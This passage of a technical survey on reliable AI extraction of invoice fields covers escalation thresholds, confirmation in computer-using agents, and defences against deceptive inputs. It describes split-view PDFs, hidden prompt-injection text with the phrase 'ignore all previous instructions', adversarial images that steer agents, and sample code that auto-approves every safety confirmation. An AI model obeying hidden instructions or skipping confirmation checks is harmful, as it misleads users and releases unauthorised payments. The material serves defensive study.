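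The accuracy estimates implied by the models' choices were also poorly calibrated. They ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

Some models made better decisions about when to escalate if the prompt stated how much worse an error was than an escalation. When an error counted as four times as bad, the correct choice was to escalate if the chance of being right was below 75%. Adding this ratio to the prompt raised the share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9% for the smaller Qwen model, and to 78.8% when the model also reasoned at length. With both changes, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

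After further training, the smaller Qwen model made the correct choice close to 100% of the time. It learned to read the stated accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. When the prompt no longer stated an accuracy, the model made one up, and correct choices fell to about 84%. A line of code can do the same comparison without mistakes, so the company should estimate the chance of error separately and use code to make the decision.

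Models also differ in what they request. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families on 50 synthetic patient records, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, for a total of 200 test cases. The models could give a diagnosis, request one more piece of evidence or hand the case to a clinician. They had no information about how much evidence remained hidden.

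At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. When the record held no further evidence, Qwen still requested more in 50% of cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. Yang and Wu also compared the evidence Qwen chose with evidence picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases with the evidence it chose and 57% with the random evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were correct about equally often, 65% of the time with chosen evidence and 67% with random evidence.

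The option to ask did not clearly make Qwen safer. A version that could only diagnose or abstain made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When Qwen could also ask, it avoided 14 of those wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the correct ones. It also made new errors in other cases, so the total number of wrong diagnoses fell only to 30. The records don't include the best action for each case, so the study cannot show which requests were justified.

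An invoice system can avoid some pointless requests for purchase order numbers by first checking whether the company requires one for that supplier and who placed the order. If a number is required, the system should ask the person who placed the order instead of the clerk who reads scans.

### When people would disagree too

A person can usually settle an invoice total by looking at the page, but some questions have no answer that everyone would accept. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested whether disagreement among AI agents can identify such questions in content moderation. Five agents ran on the same model, with prompts that emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a post and gave its reasons. Wawer and Chudziak then used embeddings to measure how similar the reasons were.

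The researchers counted the agents as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision. They compared the four possible patterns with how much human annotators had disagreed about 1,000 posts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Agents' decisions | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
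| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most when the agents raised similar considerations but reached different decisions. The patterns identified the most contested quarter of posts with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split of votes alone. Their F1 score was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the vote split and about 0.40 for flagging every post. The advantage over a score based only on the similarity of reasons held with two other models but disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt.

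Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the agents agree for similar reasons. This looks risky because, in their data, people disagreed more about those posts than about posts where the agents agreed for different reasons. With only 41 posts in the group, the average is uncertain. The study also used a single English collection of posts and did not test the method with working moderators.

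Sending a person every post on which the agents disagreed would mean reviewing 76% of all posts. On a contested post, a single reviewer gives only one person's opinion, so these cases need a written policy or several reviewers. The same applies to claims about mood in a caption, but not to most values on an invoice.

### Confirmation in computer-using agents

Computer-using agents read screenshots and operate software by clicking and typing, so a misreading can turn directly into an action. Their developers require confirmation mainly according to the type of action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* already listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for an early agent of this kind. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build such agents, sets three levels:

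| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | Final step of a password change; bypassing a browser's security warning |
| Always confirm just before the action | Financial transactions; deleting data; sending messages; installing software; medical-care actions |
| Approval in the original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading or renaming files; sharing specific data that the user approved |

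OpenAI advises developers to let the agent finish all the safe work, then pause for confirmation immediately before the risky step. This interrupts the user less often and lets them see the actual amount and recipient when approving. The confirmation request should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data. An agent can group several well-defined actions into one request, but not future steps that are still unclear. On certain websites, OpenAI also requires users to supervise ChatGPT agent while it works, which it calls watch mode.

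Google builds a similar check into its Gemini models. A safety system classifies each proposed action as allowed, blocked or requiring confirmation, and can attach an explanation for the user. The types of action it checks include payments, messages, new accounts, changes to sensitive records and legal agreements. Developers can switch off the checks for some of these, but the model may still request confirmation.

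The developer's program has to show Google's request to the user and wait for an answer. The sample code in Google's documentation prints the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting, so a program that uses it unchanged will approve every action automatically.

Microsoft warns that its computer-use tool's requests for human review come from probabilistic model behaviour, so they may not appear when a person would want a pause and may appear when none is necessary. It tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe. OpenAI found its newer GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions, but a lower rate does not guarantee that any one payment is authorised.

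The program that sends the money should therefore refuse any payment without a recorded approval, whatever the agent outputs. The approval should apply only to the payee, account and amount that the person saw. If any of these changes, the program should cancel the approval and ask again.

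## Inputs made to deceive the system

Smudges and bad scans affect invoices by chance, but an attacker can choose the field and the false value, try many versions of a file on similar software, and send only one that works. The resulting error can also cost more than the $50 average for a wrong field in the running example, because an attacker will target the most valuable field, such as the bank account number on a large invoice.

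The guarantees described so far do not cover such a file because they assume that new documents resemble the calibration set. Error rates measured on ordinary documents do not predict error rates on files designed to deceive the system. Suppose a company has certified that at most 1% of accepted fields are wrong. An attacker who finds a file that the system misreads with high confidence can send a hundred variations of it, and the system may accept them all. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) also attributes the failure of conformal guarantees under attack to a mismatch between the calibration data and data that an attacker controls. Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps only against similar attacks, and only if they arrive in about the same proportion as in the set.

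### Three aims

An attacker who makes one model output a false value can deceive a system that relies on that model alone, or a cascade whose first stage accepts the value.

An attacker who wants to deceive a system that compares models has to make them all wrong in the same way. Their agreement then raises the score of the false value. Models already share many errors without an attack, and an attacker can start from those.

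A third aim is to make the models disagree about so many inputs that review and escalation can't keep up. Even if no false value passes, this may delay genuine payments, increase the bill for the stronger model, or pressure the company into loosening its threshold.

### PDFs that show one text and supply another

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing the shapes a person sees and a separate mapping from those shapes to characters, which lets people search and copy the text. The format does not require the characters to match the shapes.

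*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) uses the term "split-view PDF" for a file that shows one text to a reader and gives another to a model. An invoice might ask for €1,250.00 on screen while the text that reaches the model asks for €12,500.00. Confidence scores give little protection because the false text is clear. The model would probably give it a high probability, repeated samples would match, and two models that received text from the same extraction program would agree.

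To find such gaps, Liu and Ming made small changes to test files and compared what different programs drew and extracted. Of 532 groups of changes, 72 altered the extracted text in at least one program, and these came down to 25 distinct gaps:

| Kind of gap | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | The file declares other text for the visible characters |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that the page does not show |
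| Reading order | 3 | Software reads the visible words in a different order from a person |
| Font decoding | 8 | The font information is incomplete, and software recovers the wrong characters |

A filter that removes invisible text can deal only with the hidden-text gaps. The other 14 involve no invisible text.

All 16 PDF programs in the study had some of the gaps, from 9 in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in PDFium. Liu and Ming then sent realistic one-page documents to seven commercial AI services and asked for a summary or the answer to a question. They counted a gap against a service if the model repeated the false text in at least one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps, Gemini 3 had 12, and the other five services had between 14 and 17. Of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service that produced the false text at least once, 161 did so in at least eight of ten attempts. When Liu and Ming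 removed only the gaps from the documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the false text.

The software that prepares the text matters more than the model that reads it. Three Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, had the same 15 gaps, so a cascade from the smallest to the largest would have repeated the same false text at a higher price. Comparing two companies' services also leaves many gaps uncovered, since GPT-5.4 had all 11 hidden-text gaps and Gemini 3 had ten of them.

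Short alterations can be harder to filter than long ones. The service for Kimi K2.6 removed most hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible code. That kind of change would alter an account number.

### Comparing the page with its text

Software can detect many of these files by rendering the page as an image, running OCR on it and comparing the result with the extracted text. Hidden text will be missing from the OCR result, and replaced text will differ. The comparison does not require knowing how the attacker hid or replaced the text.

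Reading order is harder to check. A comparison that ignores order misses words that have changed places, while one that requires the same order raises false alarms on ordinary tables and columns. One of the font gaps turns a visible ABC into CAB. Only a check that ignores order would miss this, although Liu and Ming consider it invisible to any check based on text differences because the characters are the same. Amounts and identifiers need an exact match anyway, which would catch it.

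Drawing the pages and running OCR took over 20 seconds per file on average for a collection of academic papers. Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that inspects each file's structure without drawing it, which took under 0.3 seconds. If the running example's 10,000 fields come from 500 invoices a day, the OCR comparison would take just under three hours of computer time and the scanner two and a half minutes. Invoices are usually shorter than papers, so OCR would take less time than this. A company of this size has little reason to skip the OCR comparison, though a service that handles millions of files might.

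The scanner's rules respond to all 25 gaps, but the researchers designed each rule for the gap it detects, so this says little about new attacks. They measured false alarms on two collections of public PDFs:

| Kind of gap | Files flagged, 5,000 web PDFs | Files flagged, 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
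| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

Academic papers often trigger the font rule because common typesetting software leaves out some character information. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these alarms by hand and found no attacks. If invoices resemble the web files, the scanner would flag at most 14 of 500 a day. A company that can't afford OCR for every file could run it on the flagged ones.

### When the processing route changes

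A service that reads only images of the pages avoids all 25 gaps, because the false text never appears in the images. Gemini 3's web chat seemed to work this way, although the same model had 12 gaps when Liu and Ming used its API, the interface for other software. Other models also had different numbers of gaps by different routes:

| Model | Official API | Another company's cloud | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
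| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | – | 0 |

Gemini's protection did not extend to long files. When the researchers added harmless pages before the attack page, the web chat still had no gaps at 40 and 80 pages, but it had 21 at 120 pages. The service probably switches to extracted text for long documents, perhaps to save money. It gave users no sign of the change.

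A company can avoid depending on a provider's choice by rendering the pages itself and sending the model only the images. The model then receives the same page the clerk sees, and the extracted text can still serve as a second reading.

### Detectors for hidden instructions

Hidden text can also carry an instruction to the model, for example to recommend a job applicant. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that looks for such instructions. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of ten known phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". It then renders the part of the page where the passage should appear, runs OCR on it and reports any suspicious words missing from the OCR output. A document that visibly quotes such a phrase should therefore not cause an alarm.

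PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, most of them CVs and academic papers. On 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, and took an average of 68 seconds per paper. The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the program works, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the program's list.

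PhantomLint would not flag a false invoice total, because a total does not resemble an instruction. Its second step would still be useful for invoices. A company could render the area around each extracted amount or account number as an image, run OCR on it and require the result to match the extracted value exactly.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) trained a detector on both the structure and the text of PDF files. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and kept 2,919 for the final test. The detector caught 971 of the 973 test files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean ones. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, which received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the files with hidden instructions.

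Half of the clean test files appear to have been harmless variants used as matched controls for the injected files. The study's accuracy figures imply that about 8% of these controls were wrongly flagged, and that they made up nearly all of the false alarms. The false-alarm rate on real invoices would depend on how often they resemble the controls, which the study did not measure.

The detector may also miss new ways of hiding text. When the researchers held back files with instructions hidden as acrostics, the detector scored the injected file above its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. They did not test scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector.

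### Images altered to change a caption

Sending only images to the model closes the gaps in the text, but an attacker can also alter the image. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes such an attack on BLIP, a captioning model from 2022 that divides each image into 577 small squares. With full access to the model, Parekh changed seven squares and made BLIP put a chosen word into the caption of 94% to 96% of new photographs. The same altered squares worked on different photographs, so an attacker would have to prepare them only once. Parekh tested no other captioning model and no defences.

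A second, independent caption can expose such an attack if the attacker has not prepared for it. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this on AI agents that used shopping, classified-ad and forum sites for a user. The agent ran on GPT-4o and also received captions from a smaller open model. They altered one picture on a page, too slightly for a person to notice, to make the smaller model produce a false caption. The captions contained the attacker's text 92% of the time, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks.

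Telling GPT-4o to trust the pictures over the text and to ignore suspicious instructions made no difference. A consistency check cut the attack's success rate from 31% to nearly zero. GPT-4o captioned each picture in a separate call, and its caption replaced the supplied one if the two conflicted. This required an extra call for every picture, and about 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures.

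The near-zero result applies to an attacker who ignores the check. Wu and colleagues also made pictures that misled GPT-4o's own captions 38% of the time, so they put the upper limit on a determined attacker's success rate at 38%. That limit is higher than the 31% measured without any check, so it is unclear whether the check would help against such an attacker. The true rate may be well below the limit, because an agent that relied on GPT-4o's own captions carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks.

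Some agents include an evaluator, a model that judges the finished work and can trigger a second attempt. Adding an evaluator lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received a clean caption, but raised it to 36% when the evaluator received the false caption. An evaluator should therefore examine the original image rather than a description that the attacker may have changed.

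### How far attacks transfer between models

Attackers usually can't inspect a commercial model, so they design an image to mislead several open models and try it on the commercial one. Researchers call this transfer. If one image can mislead models from several companies, comparing those models gives less protection.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 pictures so that models would describe a different scene. They made the images without querying the commercial models they later tested. The attack succeeded on GPT-5 for 93% of the pictures, on Gemini 3.5 Flash for 81% and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 64%. The best earlier attacks did about as well on GPT-5 and Gemini but reached only 20% on Claude, so a model that resists current attacks may not resist later ones.

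These rates are for each model separately, but they give a minimum for how often the attack misled all three at once. If the models received the same 100 images, the attack failed on 7 images for one model, 19 for another and 36 for the third. Those failures would cover at most 62 images, so at least 38 would have misled all three models.

However, the measure of success was loose, counting any description whose similarity to a description of the attacker's scene was at least 0.3. Only 10% to 19% of the descriptions matched all three keywords the researchers chose for the scene. Models misled by an image may therefore still differ in the details, so comparing single claims or digits should expose more attacks than comparing overall similarity. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test whether an image can make several models misread the same digit.

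Other studies report very different attack success rates, partly because they define success differently. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports about 67% on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, but it counts any attack that made the caption fit the image less well as a success. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports only 19% on two standard sets of photographs. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one attack misled two small GPT-4.1 models 69% of the time and two small GPT-5 models 33% and 47% of the time, which suggests that newer models can be more resistant.

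An image made to deceive one model may be more likely to deceive another if the two share components. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) took images designed to fool a classifier and gave them unchanged to captioning models. The false object appeared in 30% of captions for ordinary images and 41% for infrared ones. Four of the six models listed use the same image encoder, the component that turns pixels into numbers for the language model. A company that compares open models should check that their encoders differ.

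Reading shifted or cropped copies of an image exposes some accidental misreadings, but it is a doubtful defence against deliberate deception because one of the strongest earlier attacks already uses random cropping to make its images transfer better between models. A traditional OCR engine may resist images designed to fool VLMs because it has less in common with them, but these studies did not test one.

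### Guarantees against small changes

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that ordinary conformal prediction can lose its guarantee when someone alters the inputs. An adapted version restores the guarantee for changes up to a stated size by loosening the cut-off for including an answer in the prediction set, but this often makes the sets too large to be useful. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that training the model on attacked examples makes the sets smaller.

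Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, developed a rule for accepting or declining single answers. It builds on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to about 2,000 copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Let *p* be the share of copies that give this answer, σ the strength of the noise and *r* the size of the largest change to guard against. No change up to that size can alter the answer if

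*p* > Φ(*r*/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, *p* must exceed 69% for *r* = 0.25 and 84% for *r* = 0.5.

Running the model 2,000 times for every image is expensive, so the researchers run the full test only on a few hundred calibration images, which need no labels. For a new image, a quick test adds noise to one copy and accepts the answer if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. (Finding the answer itself takes another 50 runs.) Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, on average, the system accepts an answer that an attacker has changed on at most 5% of inputs. To allow for the attack, the share of calibration images that pass the quick test but fail the full one must stay below a stricter limit,

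Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − *r*/σ).

The limit tightens quickly as *r* grows, and coverage falls with it. For a standard classifier on ImageNet, the results were:

| Largest change, *r* | Limit during calibration | Coverage, quick test | Coverage, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 73% | 79% |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 56% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 46% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 29% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | – | 46% |

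In the last row, the quick test could not accept anything because it would need about 1,200 calibration images, even if none of them failed, and the researchers used only 200 to 500. A variant that calibrates with 5,000 to 20,000 noisy copies of each image accepted 22% to 39% of images at this size, on a different classifier. On a news article classifier, guarding against one inserted token lowered coverage from 100% to 71%, and guarding against three lowered it to 24%.

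The 5% limit is another limit on marginal risk. With 29% coverage, it would allow 17% of the accepted answers to have been changed by an attacker, although the measured share was about 1%. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, so an answer that was wrong before the attack can still be accepted.

The method assumes that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and changes it slightly, but a fraudster can write the whole invoice. It also covers only very small changes. The images that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made differ from their originals by about 12 on the same scale, which is 16 times the largest change in the table. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the method's performance on captions and document fields is unknown.

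Another approach is to base the decision on something the attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* does this for network traffic by scoring only features that stay the same under the attacks it considers. For a payment, the company can compare the bank account number on the invoice with the one in its own records. If they differ, someone should call the supplier on a phone number the company already has, even if the models read the invoice with high confidence.

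### Filling the review queue

Causing disagreement takes less skill than causing agreement on a chosen value, because an illegible or contradictory file may be enough. Someone who submits 100 such invoices with 20 fields each adds 2,000 fields to the queue, as many as the first model in the running example declines in a day.

There is little evidence on deliberate attacks of this kind. When Wu and colleagues misled only the evaluator, it rejected some valid actions. Some of Liu and Ming's test files made PDF programs fail or return no text, and three caused timeouts in LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer.

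A company can limit how many files each sender has in the queue at once and leave the rest pending, so that other suppliers' invoices still get checked. New senders should share one small limit, since an attacker can invent many names. Loosening the threshold to clear the backlog could release false values that the attacker has placed among the declined fields.

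## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Thresholds, review queues and payment approvals depend on assumptions about how the system behaves on new documents. A company can check these assumptions only by testing the complete system on documents it has not used before, then repeating part of the test for as long as the system runs.

### The test before launch

Lonkar recommends splitting the documents by the largest unit within which they resemble one another, such as the supplier, the template family or the month. The test then has three parts: new documents from known suppliers, documents from suppliers new to the system, and documents from a later period or a different scanner. The company should report the results for each part separately.

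The company fixes the threshold, then runs the test once. It includes timeouts and malformed outputs in the count, since leaving them out would make the system look more reliable than it is.

Suppose the test covers 10,000 fields, each from a different invoice:

| Field type | Fields | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account numbers | 500 | 300 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 1.0% |
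| Amounts | 3,000 | 2,350 | 12 | 78% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Dates and invoice numbers | 3,000 | 2,450 | 20 | 82% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Names and descriptions | 3,500 | 2,900 | 48 | 83% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80 | 80% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The test found no errors in the bank account numbers, but this shows only that their error rate is probably below 1%. That evidence is far too weak to justify releasing payments without confirmation. Most of the errors are in names and descriptions, where they do the least harm.

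Lonkar grades fields by severity, from cosmetic to legally critical, according to how the company uses them. A date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. Each critical kind of error, such as a lost minus sign or a wrong currency, has its own limit, and the system must meet every limit regardless of its average error rate. Checking several limits takes more labels. To certify seven limits of 0.1% with 95% confidence overall, the company needs, for each limit, about 4,940 accepted fields with no error of that kind, compared with 2,995 if there were only one limit.

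The report should also give the review workload and the critical errors that remain among accepted fields. A threshold fails the test if it declines more fields than staff can check, even if its error rate is acceptable. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as part of the system under test. If clerks miss 5% of the 420 errors in the declined fields, another 21 errors get through, raising the daily total from 80 to 101.

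Lonkar advises starting in shadow mode, where the system reads live documents but nothing acts on its output. The company can then let the system propose values for people to confirm, and later let it release low-risk fields automatically.

### Groups that an overall error rate can hide

An error rate of 1% overall can include a group of documents that the system reads badly. Suppose 5% of the accepted fields come from handwritten forms:

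| | Accepted fields a day | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten forms | 400 | 32 | 8.0% |
| Printed documents | 7,600 | 48 | 0.6% |
| All | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% |

The handwritten forms produce 40% of the errors. Having a clerk check all 400 of these fields would cost $400 a day and prevent $1,600 in losses. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of documents. If handwritten forms grew to 10% of accepted fields, the rate would rise to 1.4%, even if the system read each kind of document as well as before.

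*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measured this effect on multiple-choice science questions, with a limit of 10% errors among released answers. The researchers set a single threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, the error rate never exceeded the limit for either model. The researchers graded difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could exaggerate the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate with a single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

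Their full method also protects groups within groups:

1. Arrange the groups in a tree, for example all documents, then handwritten forms, then handwritten forms from one supplier.
2. Divide the accepted chance of failure equally among all the groups.
3. Starting with the smallest groups, set a threshold for each using the exact binomial bound. For a larger group, use only the examples that its subgroups have not already accepted.
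4. Accept a new input if it passes the threshold of its smallest group or, failing that, of a larger group that contains it.

On the ordinary mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 11% of trials for Qwen and 9% for Llama. The tree of thresholds never exceeded it, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and by 22 percentage points, to about 48%, for Llama. On a harder exam, two of the three models tested could not release any answers.

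Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When the researchers tightened a single threshold to match the tree's coverage, it protected the worst group about equally well. The tree's advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage without guesswork. The method also tries 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number tried, so its stated guarantee is too strong. A company could use fixed-sequence testing within each group instead.

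Each group needs its own labels. With five groups and a 5% chance of failure overall, certifying a 1% error limit takes at least 459 accepted fields from each group, with no errors. A random calibration set of 2,000 fields would contain only about 100 from handwritten forms, so the company must label extra handwritten forms or send all handwritten forms to a clerk. It should define only a few groups that it has reason to worry about.

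Adaptive auditing can help find groups that nobody thought to define. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), a model uses the labels collected so far to learn where the system performs badly, then directs further labelling there. Because this sample favours bad cases, its plain average would overstate the overall error rate.

### What changes after launch

A test result applies to the documents and software in use at the time. Suppliers redesign their invoices, and an office may buy a scanner that compresses images more heavily. The new documents are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, and wrong readings may pass the old threshold.

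The model can change too, even if its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers requested one token at a time, compared its log-probability with earlier values, and identified 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. The researchers asked two of the providers about suspected changes. Both declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

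*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can change a model's configuration and still regard it as the same model, so a dated version name does not guarantee the same behaviour. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that compliance documents may then describe a different system from the one in use.

Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold. In the study of science questions, a prompt that asked Qwen to reason step by step raised the error rate among released answers to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. Rewording the original prompt more formally had almost no effect, so a company cannot tell from the size of an edit whether it needs to recalibrate.

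*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic tests that block a model update until it meets set standards. These tests work only if the company knows about the update. To detect unannounced updates, software can reread the same set of invoice images every day. A lasting change in the readings or scores points to a change in the model or the software around it.

Lonkar recommends testing again after any change to the model, OCR software, prompt, image preparation, validation rules or threshold. The company should keep the last approved combination so that it can be restored. A rise in unfamiliar templates or blurred scans is a reason to label more documents, but it doesn't show by itself that errors have increased.

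### Weighting old labels to match new documents

If only the mix of documents has changed, the company can reuse its old labels by weighting them. The weight for each kind of document is its share of new documents divided by its share of the calibration set. When handwritten forms grow from 5% to 10% of accepted fields, each handwritten example gets a weight of 2 and each printed one a weight of 0.95. The weighted error rate is then 1.4%, as calculated above. The company can use this estimate to tighten the threshold before the errors occur.

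Bai and Jin extend SCoRE in this way, and *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a version for calibration sets that grow over time. The latter version assumes the correct weights are known, but a company usually has to estimate them. Weighting also assumes that the error rate for each kind of document has stayed the same, and a new scanner or model may change that rate. Weighting cannot help with a template that never appeared in the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight.

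Large weights also make estimates less precise. If handwritten forms grew from 5% to 50% of the total, 2,000 weighted examples would give an estimate only as precise as about 380 unweighted ones. Labelling new examples often works better. In the science-question study, weighting the old examples when moving Llama's threshold from one exam to another raised coverage from 29% to 38%. Setting a new threshold on 100 labelled questions from the second exam gave 56%, and using 500 gave 70%.

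### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Online methods change the threshold as results arrive. Adaptive conformal inference uses the rule

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (loss − α),

where α is the target, γ the step size, and the loss 1 for a released error and 0 for anything else. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.01, each released error raises the threshold by 0.0099, and every other output lowers it by 0.0001. The movements balance when one output in 100 is a released error. This holds for any sequence of documents, provided that the threshold stays within the range of the scores, but it is a long-run limit on marginal risk.

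Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested the rule on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. (The paper prints the rule with the sign reversed, which would loosen the threshold after every error.) When the data changed gradually, the fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 cases, and the adaptive threshold missed in one. When Kotte moved thresholds to different datasets, both kinds exceeded the 10% limit on errors among released answers in 14 of 16 cases.

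In those 16 cases, the models were wrong on at least 40% of inputs, so any method would have had to decline a large share. If a system accepts a share *p* of inputs, at most α*p* of all inputs can be released errors, and at most 1 − *p* can be declined errors. With an overall error rate of μ, the share declined must therefore be at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α).

If a new scanner raised the invoice system's error rate from 5% to 15%, the system would have to decline 14% of fields to meet a 1% error target, up from 4%, even if its confidence score perfectly separated wrong fields from correct ones. With a real score, it would have to decline many more.

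The adaptive rule also requires a label showing whether each released output was right. Kotte proves that no method with labels only for released outputs can both keep releasing answers and guarantee their error rate under every possible change. A monitor that received labels for all inputs, including declined ones, met the error-rate limit in all 16 cases. Most companies have neither kind of feedback, because their clerks label only the declined fields.

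### Auditing accepted values

Corrections to declined fields do not show how many accepted fields are wrong. Suppose an unannounced model update raises the errors among accepted fields from 80 to 240 a day but leaves the declined group unchanged. The clerks still find 420 errors in the 2,000 declined fields, so their reports do not change.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that learn the right answer only when they decline. The paper's solution is to decline some inputs at random, including ones the system could have answered. For invoices, this means having people check a random sample of accepted values.

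Suppose people check 300 accepted fields a week, and the company investigates if seven or more are wrong:

| True error rate | Expected errors among 300 | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 6 | 39% |
| 3% | 9 | 79.7% |
| 5% | 15 | 99.3% |

When the error rate is at the intended 1%, the audit raises a false alarm about once every 31 weeks. If the rate rises to 3%, there is a 96% chance of an alarm within two weeks. At $1 a check, the audit costs $300 a week. An undetected rise from 1% to 3% would cost $40,000 in a five-day week with 40,000 accepted fields.

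As in calibration, the auditors should not see the system's answers before giving their own. If they miss 30% of the errors, the chance of an alarm at a 3% error rate falls from about 80% to 44%. They also need extra samples from small groups, since a random sample of 300 fields would include only about 15 from handwritten forms. To estimate the overall error rate, the company then weights each group's error rate by its share of accepted fields.

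Model-made labels can make an audit more precise without replacing it. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a second model label a large sample and people label a small one. The small sample shows how far the model's labels misstate the error rate, and the software corrects the estimate from the large sample accordingly. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Monitoring without any human labels would require hard-to-check assumptions about the models.

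This monitor follows the average error rate since launch, so it is slow to detect a late change. After 50 weeks at 1%, five weeks at 3% would raise the average only to 1.2%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead calculates an upper bound on selective risk from labels on a random sample of items within a recent window.

Audits can also adjust the threshold directly. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people check everything below the threshold and a random share of everything above it. Errors below the threshold lower it slightly, while errors found above it raise it sharply because each one represents many others that people did not check.

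The method controls the share of all the model's errors that escape checking, which is 80 out of 500, or 16%, in the invoice example. With a 10% target, a 5% spot-check rate and a step size of 0.01, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, and an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. The expected share of escaped errors differs from the target by at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) ÷ expected number of errors.

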